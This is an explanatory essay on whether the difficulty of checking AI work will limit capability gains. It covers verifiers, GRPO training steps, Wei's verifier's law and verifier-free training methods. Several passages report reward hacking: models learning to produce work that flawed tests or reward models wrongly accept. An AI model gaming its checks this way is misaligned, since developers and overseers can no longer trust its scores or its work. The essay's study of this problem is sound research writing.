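# The verifier bottleneck: whether the difficulty of checking AI work will limit gains in AI capability

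## How verifiers are used to improve AI systems

The verifier bottleneck is a proposed limit on progress in artificial intelligence. Developers improve AI models largely by having them attempt tasks and scoring the attempts. The argument is that scoring will come to limit progress, because models learn to produce programs, proofs and reports faster than people or automated systems learn to judge them.

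The *generator* is the model that produces candidate answers, programs, proofs or other work. It is now usually a large language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It picks each token partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The *verifier* is anything that scores a candidate. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, write it as a function V(x, y) that returns a score for an output y on a task x. In the simplest case, the score is 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". If the verifier needs a reference answer, x can include it.

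*Ground truth* is the correct verdict on a candidate. Egashira and colleagues use V* for a hypothetical verifier that always returns this verdict. They note that V* often takes too many resources to use or is impossible to build, so developers train with an approximation. Developers sometimes also have to decide what counts as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example of a model that reaches a correct final answer through faulty steps. Whether the verifier should accept that answer depends on whether the developer wants correct answers or valid reasoning.

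### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is a short program that compares the model's final answer with a stored answer key. For a set of grade-school word problems, the Allen Institute for AI's *Tulu 3* (2024) extracted the final number from each response and checked it against the key, so the working before that number did not affect the score.

Unit tests serve as verifiers for software. Each one runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and checks the result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a pipeline for collecting such tests in bulk. The pipeline takes a real bug fix from the code-sharing site GitHub, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its broken state. The tests qualify as a verifier only if they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. The model then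 gets the broken project with a description of the bug, and scores 1 if its repair passes the tests.

A proof checker works on mathematics written in a formal language such as Lean. The core of Lean is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) sampled 32 candidate proofs per theorem and based the reward on whether Lean accepted each complete proof. This is about as close to ground truth as a practical verifier gets, but Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement means what the mathematician had in mind, which Gupta and Joshi note is a separate question.

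For work without an answer key or a test, such as an essay, developers use other models as verifiers. A *reward model* learns to predict a quality score, often from human preferences between pairs of responses. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs, using preferences from an earlier DeepSeek model instead of people. That model compared each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled because judges tend to favour a response because of its position. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

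An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade another model's output, usually with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The Qwen Team's rubric for web pages covers function, appearance, layout and ease of use. In one version, the judge opens the page in a live browser and clicks through it before grading. Developers combine these methods. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used rules and test cases where checking was easy and an LLM judge with a rubric where it was hard.

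Human experts also act as verifiers, such as when a senior engineer reads a proposed change and decides whether it goes into the product. The Qwen Team says expert review is faithful to what people want and hard to game, but cannot scale. Some questions require a real-world experiment to settle. If a model proposes a molecule to block a certain protein, chemists have to make the molecule and measure whether it binds, which can take weeks and yields a single result. If the aim is to cure a patient, binding is only an approximate measure of success.

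### Where a verifier acts

The best-known use of verifiers is in training, where developers use the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, describe the basic unit as a task, which consists of a prompt and a grader. In one of their examples, the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Developers use most of these tasks for reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. They also use verifiers to select successful attempts, then train a model to imitate them.

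Training a model with a verifier requires scoring a great many answers. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on mathematics, code and logic problems using only rule-based checks. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers. A person spending one minute on each answer would have needed more than 40 working years to score them all. The model was given no human-written solutions during this training, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

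Numbers like these are why the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, says a task should be resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). A task with an answer key easily meets all three conditions, unlike the chemists' work on their molecule.

A verifier can also choose among sampled answers after training. In *best-of-N selection*, the weights stay fixed, the generator produces N candidates, and the user sees the one the verifier scores highest. The gain depends on how often the verifier picks correctly. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes the method for coding agents, which are models that run commands and edit files on their own. The agent makes several complete attempts at fixing a bug, and a verifier selects one. A finer-grained variant samples several possible next actions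 at one point in the work and scores those. An answer key can't be used for this selection because a user's new question has no stored answer to compare with.

Once the work is finished, someone has to decide whether to accept it, whether that means merging code, publishing a proof or shipping a product. A good verifier reduces how much that person has to check. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the Fields Medal-winning proofs about the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Lean checks each step, so a referee doesn't have to, but the referee still has to read the definitions and the final statement, for the reason Gupta and Joshi give.

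The same verifier can be used in more than one of these places. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, learned through reinforcement learning on formal proofs, and the core of Lean also checks every proof that the finished system outputs, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. More often, each place needs a different verifier, because the number of checks differs so much. An expert may reasonably spend a week deciding whether to accept a finished piece of work, since that happens only once, but not a week on each of five million answers in a training run. A mistake in training can also do more harm, because a bad score changes the model's weights and can affect every later response, while a bad choice among samples spoils only one.

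### One step of training

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model by automatically scoring its sampled answers and making the better-scored ones more likely. The term comes from *Tulu 3*, which took the usual recipe for training on human preferences and replaced the reward model with a function that checks answers. The function returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Most later work uses 1 and 0.

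A common way to turn those scores into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It grades on a curve. The trainer samples a group of answers to one question, and each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, the trainer samples four answers, and only the first is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times. Their average is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or about 0.433.

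| Sampled answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 384 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the first response and lowers it for the tokens in the other three. The push towards the right response is three times as strong as the push away from each wrong one. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a muddled line in the middle of the successful attempt gets the same encouragement as the good lines around it. (Many recipes also penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point, which limits how far the scores can move it.)

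Now suppose all four answers are right. Every score is 1 and the mean is 1, so every score minus the mean is 0. The differences are also 0 if all four answers are wrong. In both cases the standard deviation is 0 too, so in practice programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and all four advantages come out as 0. The scores then don't change the model, so a verifier that passes every answer is as useless for training as one that passes none. Training needs a verifier that scores the model's better attempts above its worse ones, at whatever level the model has reached.

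Bay and Yearick (2026) made this precise in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G answers are right, the update is the standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G, times a term for the direction from the wrong answers towards the right ones. For four answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 when two are right, 0.433 when one or three are, and 0 when all are right or all are wrong.

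Unanimous groups are common even when the verifier is perfect, because many questions are too easy or too hard for the model. If the model solves a question with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, this probability is under 1% for a question the model gets right half the time, and about 66% for one it gets right 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups of eight at 44% across Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates.

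In the training recipe from *DAPO* (2025), the trainer keeps sampling questions and discards those whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full. Suppliers of training tasks try to avoid such questions in the first place. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%.

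### False positives and false negatives

The verifier described so far makes no mistakes, but real verifiers make two kinds. A *false positive* is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct candidate that it rejects.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the test suite runs the function only on [3, 1, 2] and [5]. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle element passes both tests. But the median of an even-length list is the average of the two middle numbers, and on [1, 2, 3, 4] this program returns 3 instead of 2.5. The program is a false positive because it is wrong but passes, since the tests include no lists of even length.

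If we then add a test for the empty list, copied from a project whose error message contained a typo, a correct median function that spells the message properly will fail the test, which is a false negative. The Qwen Team found real tasks whose tests required output with a typo.

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of *wrong* candidates it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of *right* candidates it rejects. A verifier can do well on one and badly on the other. Answer-key programs mostly err by rejecting right answers. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Tests mostly err by accepting wrong candidates. Another audit in their survey used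 a program that searched for weaknesses. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software bugs, it found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests.

The four answers to 17 × 24 show what each error does to a training step. If the verifier wrongly accepts 398, the scores become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages 1, 1, −1, −1. The wrong answer now gets the same push as the right one, whose push has dropped from 1.73 to 1. When a model learns to regularly produce work that the verifier wrongly accepts, scoring well without doing what the task intended, researchers call it *reward hacking*. If the verifier instead wrongly rejects 408, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, and the update is the same as if the model had not found the right answer.

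## The argument that verification will limit AI progress

The verifier bottleneck argument starts from training steps like these and draws a conclusion about AI progress as a whole. It has four premises:

1. Once models have learned what they can by imitating human work, further improvement comes from scoring their outputs.
2. The gain depends on how well the score separates good work from bad, including when training pushes the generator to raise its score.
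3. As generators improve, their mistakes get harder to detect, and verifiers do not improve as fast.
4. The skill that models gain where checking is good does not carry over enough to tasks where checking is poor.

The conclusion is that progress slows or stops where good verification runs out.

The conclusion does not follow if any one premise is false. If skill transferred freely between domains, developers could train a model on mathematics and code and it would also give good legal advice. If verifiers improved as fast as generators, checking might be expensive, but it would not limit progress.

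### The case for the premises

A model that only imitates has no obvious way to get much better than the people it imitates. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason for training without human-written solutions. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner contrasts imitation with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and became far better than the best human players.

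However, the score can come from the model itself. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that reward a model for being confident, or for giving an answer that matches its other answers to the same question. If these methods worked well enough, nobody would have to build a verifier and the bottleneck would matter much less.

The 17 × 24 example makes it fairly clear that the gain depends on the score. A judge that grades 95 of 100 ordinary essays correctly may still be a bad signal when a model trains against its scores for a long time, because training makes high-scoring essays more likely, including the kinds that the judge overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

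DeepSeek's choices show how this can limit training. It avoided reward models throughout the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training because it had seen generators exploit them in large training runs. The final model, DeepSeek-R1, also had to handle tasks that rules couldn't check, such as writing. DeepSeek used a reward model for those, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. It could therefore do much more useful training where the verifier was reliable.

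The premise that verifiers will fall behind rests on two claims. The first is that mistakes get harder to find. Yang and colleagues note that checking takes more resources as models reason for longer and agents take more steps, and that on tasks near the limit of human expertise, evaluators may need a model's help to spot errors. The second is that verifiers will improve more slowly than the models they check, and the evidence for this is thinner. According to *The Verification Horizon*, no fixed reward stays effective as a coding model improves, so developers must keep improving verification along with the model. This doesn't show that they will fail to keep up.

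Verifiers could plausibly do better than they have. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) agrees that verification has not scaled the way generation has, but calls it underexplored and reports consistent gains in accuracy from scoring on a finer scale, repeating the evaluation, and splitting the criteria into parts. Verifiers may have lagged partly because developers put less work into them.

It also matters how much harder the mistakes get. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and catches 90% of wrong ones, and half of the generator's answers are wrong. About 9% of the accepted answers are then wrong. If the generator improves until only 10% of its answers are wrong and the verifier still catches 90% of those, the figure falls to about 1%. The verifier would have to get so bad that it caught only 10% of wrong answers before the accepted work was as unreliable as at the start. So someone who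 just wants to use the answers can put up with a lot of decline in checking. Training can't, because by then a wrong answer gets the same score as a right one nine times out of ten. (Developers also move on to harder tasks as models master the easier ones, so the error rate doesn't stay low for long.)

Whether skill carries over from automatically graded tasks to others is perhaps the argument's most contested premise. Toner asks which areas besides mathematics and code developers can grade automatically, and how much skill will carry over from those areas to the rest. She already sees some carryover. Researchers had found that adding code to a model's early training data improved its logical reasoning on other problems, and habits such as noticing a mistake and backtracking should help almost anywhere. In April 2025 she guessed that automatic grading would reach only a small proportion of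 the tasks people care about, but that enough skill would carry over for developers to train models on many of the others with small, hand-picked training sets. If she is right, the bottleneck argument fails for those tasks.

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) is much more pessimistic. Reed thinks models get good at what they practise. He cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, of one engineer spending about a week on an environment to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. He also expects that if reinforcement learning generalised widely, AI companies would have shown it by now. This is weak evidence against wide generalisation, because a company might pay for a narrow fix even while its models were also improving in general.

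Public information is often not enough to tell whether an AI system improved because its work was better verified or because skill carried over from other training. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, got strong reviews for work outside mathematics and code. Toner could not tell whether OpenAI had found a way to grade browsing tasks at scale, or whether earlier training in mathematics and code had made browsing easy to learn.

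### Wei's verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published by the AI researcher Jason Wei in July 2025, is the best-known statement of the link between checking and progress. Wei starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a filled-in grid. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum more or less means adding them again. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

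Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, though a team of engineers needs years to build one. This example is less convincing, because how easy a task is to check depends on how thorough the check needs to be. A layperson can see that the photos load but can't tell whether the site leaks passwords.

How hard an answer is to check also depends on preparation. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough test suite does much the same for a program. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous players would help check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer might not be on it.

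The law itself has two parts. Wei says that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that tasks "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". He breaks verifiability down into five properties. One problem that has all five is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1, which is the kind of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve works on by proposing solutions, scoring them and trying again. The diet does much worse:

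| Property | Packing 11 hexagons | The bison and broccoli diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | A smaller outer hexagon is better | People want better health but weigh its parts differently |
| Fast: checking a solution takes seconds | A program measures the hexagon and looks for overlaps | A trial takes years |
| Scalable: a developer can check many solutions at once | Each check needs a little computing power | Each trial needs its own volunteers |
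| Low noise: the score closely tracks quality | The measured size is the quality | Volunteers differ, and some will cheat on the diet |
| Continuous reward: the score ranks many solutions | Size ranks all of them | Health outcomes can rank diets, given enough volunteers |

Wei supports this argument by noting that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. But he also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Existing benchmarks therefore include many checkable tasks that AI has mastered but very few uncheckable tasks, solved or unsolved, so they provide little evidence about how AI progress differs between the two.

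Karpathy published his version in November 2025. He argues that AI automates work that a developer can *verify*, whereas the computers of the 1980s automated work that a programmer could *specify* as exact rules. His three conditions, that a task be resettable, efficient and rewardable, overlap with Wei's list, but Wei doesn't mention resetting. That condition excludes many tasks. You can restart a coding task from the same files a thousand times, but you can't restart a real negotiation, because the other side remembers your earlier offers. In *Grant Sanderson*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly objects that checkability is not enough, because a model also needs to be able to repeat the task many times.

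### What the law leaves open

Wei predicts that AI will solve checkable tasks. The bottleneck argument depends on something close to the converse, that AI will not solve uncheckable ones. Wei's prediction doesn't imply this, just as "everyone who studies will pass" doesn't imply that everyone who doesn't study will fail.

The part of the law about ease of training comes closer, since it implies that the harder a task is to check, the harder it is to train a model on it. But this covers only training on the task itself. A model might learn to give good legal advice without anyone scoring that advice, by imitating lawyers and applying reasoning skills it learned from mathematics. Karpathy says imitation and generalisation are the routes left for unverifiable tasks, though he doesn't expect much from either. Wei's law therefore implies a bottleneck only if these routes are not good enough. *DeepSeek-R1*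 predicts that AI will surpass people on tasks that a verifier can effectively evaluate, but says only that the lack of robust feedback "may hinder progress" on other tasks.

The claim that checkable tasks will be solved also has a problem. Alperen Keles, a blogger whose earlier writing Wei recommends, gives the example of prime factorisation, finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. Checking an answer only takes multiplication, but when the number is large, checking a wrong answer doesn't show *how* wrong it is. A model training on such numbers would probably score 0 on every attempt, and it can't learn from a group of identical scores. Keles has revised his earlier claim that "Verifiability is the Limit" to "Verifiable Progress is the Limit".

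Wei can reply that his law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and that his fifth property requires a score that ranks attempts. That seems fair, but with these conditions the law covers fewer tasks than its slogan implies.

### Four versions of the conclusion

"Progress slows or stops" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The boldest version of the argument is that models will reach a ceiling on tasks that are hard to check, however much computing power developers add. Good evidence for this would be several generations of models that levelled off on such tasks while still improving on checkable ones, then improved again when someone supplied a better verifier. Without that renewed improvement, the plateau might have another cause, such as a lack of data. Steady gains on work that only people can grade would be evidence against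 a ceiling.

A crude measure can make AI progress seem to have hit a limit. The forum post *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each made three attempts to reproduce an AI safety experiment. In the experiment, two programs argue about what digit an image shows by revealing pixels to a judge. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed on a pass/fail measure, but scores on a list of 14 requirements improved from GPT-3.5 onwards. Some of the later attempts failed narrowly, for example because a missing minus sign made the two opponents cooperate.

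The post adds that in 2023 the task would have looked unverifiable, because the attempts were too poor for a checker to tell apart. This is a useful warning against reading too much into a flat line. But it is only one code-heavy task for which someone could write down 14 requirements, and nobody has a list like that for judging whether a research idea will matter.

Reed defends a milder version of the argument, in which AI advances at a *slower pace* but superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically everything) is still possible. He thinks that even if AI fully automates AI research, progress in most other fields will have to wait for feedback from real use. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, meaning that there is no public, step-by-step record of how start-ups raise money like the one that exists for writing software. He doubts that simulation can fill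 the gap, because some of the information doesn't exist until customers choose.

If Reed is right, a model's skill in a field should rise mainly after developers start collecting results from that field. A model that became an excellent negotiator before its developer had any data from real negotiations would be evidence against him. Comparing how fast models improve in different fields is harder, because ten points on a mathematics exam and ten points on a rubric for legal memos are not the same amount of progress, and developers may have spent far more on one field than on the other.

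A third possibility is *uneven abilities*, where AI becomes much better at checkable work than at other work. Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence" because tasks differ in how easily they can be checked, and Karpathy gives the same explanation for the jaggedness he already sees. Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that we should expect AI capabilities to stay extremely uneven. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a 2026 conference talk, contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions. This unevenness doesn't require a slowdown, because every ability could improve quickly while the gaps between them stayed wide.

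The unevenness in AI capability supports the bottleneck argument only if it follows checkability. Code is easy to check, but Reed attributes models' skill at it to the internet holding code itself and not just descriptions of it, which is true of few other kinds of work. The two explanations predict different results for board games. It is easy to check who won a game of Dominion, and there is plenty of written advice on how to play, but Reed says that Anthropic's Claude isn't great at it. That fits his view that models need records of a task or practice at it, and shows that checkability doesn't help until someone uses it for training.

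Comparisons within one field would be more informative, because they hold more other factors constant. In mathematics, a proof is relatively easy to check, but the value of a new concept is not. Dwarkesh gives the example of group theory, the study of symmetry that grew out of Évariste Galois's work on equations. Mathematicians at first rejected Galois's papers, and it took perhaps a century for it to become clear how useful the idea was. If models became as good at inventing concepts like this as they are at proving theorems, checkability would look like a poor explanation for why they do better at some tasks than others.

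In the last version of the argument, AI's work waits in a *queue for human review*, which limits how fast people can use the work, not how capable AI becomes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. In the model, the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and checking becomes the main constraint on economic growth.

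The widening gap follows largely from the assumption that human time keeps verification expensive. If AI could do the checking reliably, that cost would fall too. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors. How often that happens has to be measured in experiments and can't be derived from an economic model.

Signs of a queue would include finished work piling up while it waits for approval, and output that rises when a firm hires reviewers but not when it buys a better model. If firms cut back on human review and their products failed no more often, that would count against this version. The length of the queue alone isn't a good measure. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms into using unchecked work, which would shorten the queue but increase the number of hidden mistakes.

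## Whether models can improve without an external verifier

The first premise of the bottleneck argument is that improvement beyond imitation comes from scoring. This is open to challenge, because researchers have proposed several training methods that they say need no verifier. But a method with no verifier in its training loop can still depend on somebody's judgement of what is right, for example in the choice of training data.

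### Imitating expert solutions

The oldest alternative to scoring a model's own attempts is more imitation. Developers take worked solutions, often from a stronger model, and adjust the weights of the model they are training to make every token in those solutions more likely.

Training on a stronger model's solutions can make a good model worse. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems, and its average score on three hard contests fell from 61.8% to 59.8%. They attribute the drop to the solutions' concise style, which they say taught the model to reason more briefly.

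*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same collection of problems and found that the effect depended on whether Qwen3's "thinking" mode was on. In this mode, the model writes long exploratory reasoning before it answers, and imitation left its average almost unchanged, at 63.0%. With thinking off, imitation raised the average from 19.3% to 50.0%, while reinforcement learning reached only 23.7%. But the model had already scored 63.1% with thinking on before this training, so it had mostly learned to use an ability it already had.

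*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proved that imitation falls behind verification as models write longer answers. In the paper's setting, one developer trains a model to copy n correct solutions from an expert. Another gets n of the model's own attempts with accurate scores, trains a verifier on them, and then trains the model to do well by that verifier. Both models may write up to H tokens per problem. Each token scores 0 until the model reaches the right answer and 1 after that. If H is 1,000, a model that reaches the answer at token 300 scores about 700, so a model scores higher by solving more problems and solving them sooner.

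In the worst case, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the expert's by an amount of order H/√n, where H is the token budget and n is the amount of training data. The verifier-trained model falls short by at most order H/n. If the training data grows in step with the token budget, so that n = H, the shortfalls become √H and 1. At 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants, the imitator's reward is about 100 below the expert's, and the verifier-trained model's is at most about 1 below.

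The advantage of verification therefore grows with the square root of H. This advantage is an absolute difference in reward, and the maximum reward also grows, so the theorem is compatible with a lead that shrinks as a share of the maximum. For example, a lead of 100 out of 10,000 is 1%, while a lead of 1,000 out of a million is 0.1%.

It also needs several assumptions:

- The starting model's correct solutions must vary a lot in how many tokens they take. An imitator then has to copy direct solutions and rambling ones alike, because it has no scores to tell it which are better.
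- The starting model must have a reasonable chance of producing a solution clearly better than its own average. Otherwise the scores have nothing good to pick out.
- The expert can't be too different from the starting model, which excludes copying from a vastly better one.
- The scores on the training attempts must be correct.

The last assumption matters most here, because the bottleneck argument is about tasks where nobody can score the attempts, and the theorem doesn't apply to those. The imitator also depends on verification, since all its examples are correct solutions. Setlur and colleagues note that a common way to get such examples is to sample many attempts and keep the correct ones. In that case, the attempts are checked against an answer key before training starts.

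Setlur and colleagues tested the theory on competition mathematics problems, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The imitators learned from traces that joined a random number of wrong solutions to a right one, which was meant to teach them to keep trying. For the verifier-based method, the team used best-of-N selection with a trained verifier instead of reinforcement learning, which would have cost too much at this scale. Selection matched the imitators' accuracy with about an eighth of the tokens, or with less than a sixth of the training data. It scored 4.7 points higher than the imitators on problems whose solutions varied most in length, and 2.1 points lower on those whose solutions varied least.

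That reversal is good evidence for the mechanism in the theorem. The experiment is weaker evidence against imitation in general, because traces padded with random failures are wasteful to copy. However, selection also beat s1, a model trained on the reasoning of Google's Gemini, when both used the same number of tokens.

### Rewarding the reference answer

Fields such as law and chemistry have many questions with known answers, but often no simple program can tell whether a model's answer means the same thing as the reference answer. Developers can use a second model to compare the two, but it takes up memory, and the model being trained may learn to exploit its mistakes. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, a training method that doesn't need the second model.

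The model writes its reasoning about a question, and the trainer inserts the reference answer before the model gives its own. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. If one line of reasoning about 17 × 24 makes "408" 90% likely and another makes it 10% likely, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.1.

Ordinary RLVR would sample an answer after each line of reasoning and score it 1 or 0. Over many samples, the scores would average 0.9 and 0.1 as well. With x for the question, z for the reasoning, y for the sampled answer and y* for the reference:

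$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\right] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

When only one string counts as correct, VeriFree optimizes the same objective as exact-match RLVR, but with less noise because it doesn't sample answers. It also trains the model to give the reference answer, weighted by the probability the model assigns to that answer after its reasoning. Without that weight, a model that had reasoned its way to 7 apples would still learn to follow that reasoning with the correct answer, 6.

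VeriFree raised the Qwen3-8B base model's score from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics. Training with a model as verifier raised it to 65.9%. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods scored almost the same, at 46.9% and 47.0%.

The method works, but it still relies on reference answers to check the model's work. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions, after discarding every question whose answer had seven or more tokens and using a larger model to filter out bad data. They needed short answers because the reward depends on the exact wording, so a right answer in another form gets little credit. Gupta and Joshi describe this as trading the false positives of model verifiers for the false negatives of exact matching.

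This tradeoff can be worthwhile. Gupta and Joshi report that RLPR, a related method that averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens, was much better than the alternatives at separating right from wrong answers on general questions. Measured against human labels, it scored about 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a model verifier scored 0.69 and a rule-based one scored 0.61.

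VeriFree extends automatic scoring to the many subjects with short, known answers, though someone still has to know those answers. It is less suited to essays, because even an excellent writer has practically no chance of reproducing a particular reference essay word for word.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

*On-policy self-distillation* trains a model to match the predictions it makes when given more context. Zhao and colleagues use two copies of one model, a student and a teacher. The student gets only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher gets the problem, a reference solution and the student's attempt, and computes the probabilities of possible next tokens at every point in that attempt. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

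Suppose the student computes 17 × 24 by writing "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58" and answers 398. With the solution in its context, the teacher should give "68" a much higher probability where the student wrote "58". The correction applies to the mistake itself, whereas GRPO would penalize every token of the attempt equally. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains the idea by noting that a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can produce one unaided, and that a worked solution or a failed test gives it more information for that judgment.

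Zhao and colleagues used self-distillation to raise Qwen3-8B's average contest score from 61.8% to 64.8%, compared with 64.0% for reinforcement learning. Both results are the best scores reached at any point in training, which makes both methods look better than they are. Self-distillation also generated far less text in training, with one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

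The natural explanation is that the student learns from the solution that the teacher can see. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this by changing what the teacher received. These are Qwen3-8B's averages on the same three contests:

| Teacher's extra context | Student tested with thinking on | Student tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| The problem's own solution | 65.0% | 33.1% |
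| A different problem's solution | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| No solution | 65.3% | 44.6% |

The solution made no useful difference. The large gains on the right depended on the teacher having thinking on while the student trained with it off, as in Zhao and colleagues' original recipe. The student picked up the habit of thinking at length, much as it had from imitation.

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) also found that a different problem's solution worked at least as well as the problem's own. With thinking off for both copies, the different problem's solution raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 28.5% to 55.8%, while the problem's own solution raised it to 45.0%. Adhinarta and colleagues saw almost no gain on such tests when the teacher's thinking was off, so the two teams disagree about where the improvement comes from,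 but they agree that the teacher doesn't need the answer. The context did have to be mathematical in Ichihara and colleagues' tests, since solutions to physics problems reduced accuracy and made many answers repeat endlessly.

A related method, SDPO, gives the teacher a successful attempt from the same batch and the error messages from failed tests. It still relies on a verifier, because the tests decide which attempts are successful. In the original experiments, SDPO outperformed reinforcement learning on programming problems, but the models were trained and tested on the same problems. When Adhinarta and colleagues held out half the problems, SDPO lowered accuracy on that half by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points for three models, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points. Their experiments cover only two recipes and models of up to 14 billion parameters, and newer variants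 may do better.

Most versions of self-distillation still rely on a verifier, but its role has moved into the context given to the teacher. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) lists the usual sources of that context as ground-truth solutions, verified solutions, feedback from the environment and successful attempts. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) mentions an exception, in which the teacher receives the answer that most of the model's own attempts reach.

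A more ambitious proposal is to use self-distillation for learning on the job. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh's website, describes a hypothetical model that works alongside someone for a week and builds up a long record of what it has seen. The teacher is the model with that record in its context, and the student is the model without it. According to the essay, one advantage is that this requires no verifiable reward, only a model that learns the right things during the week.

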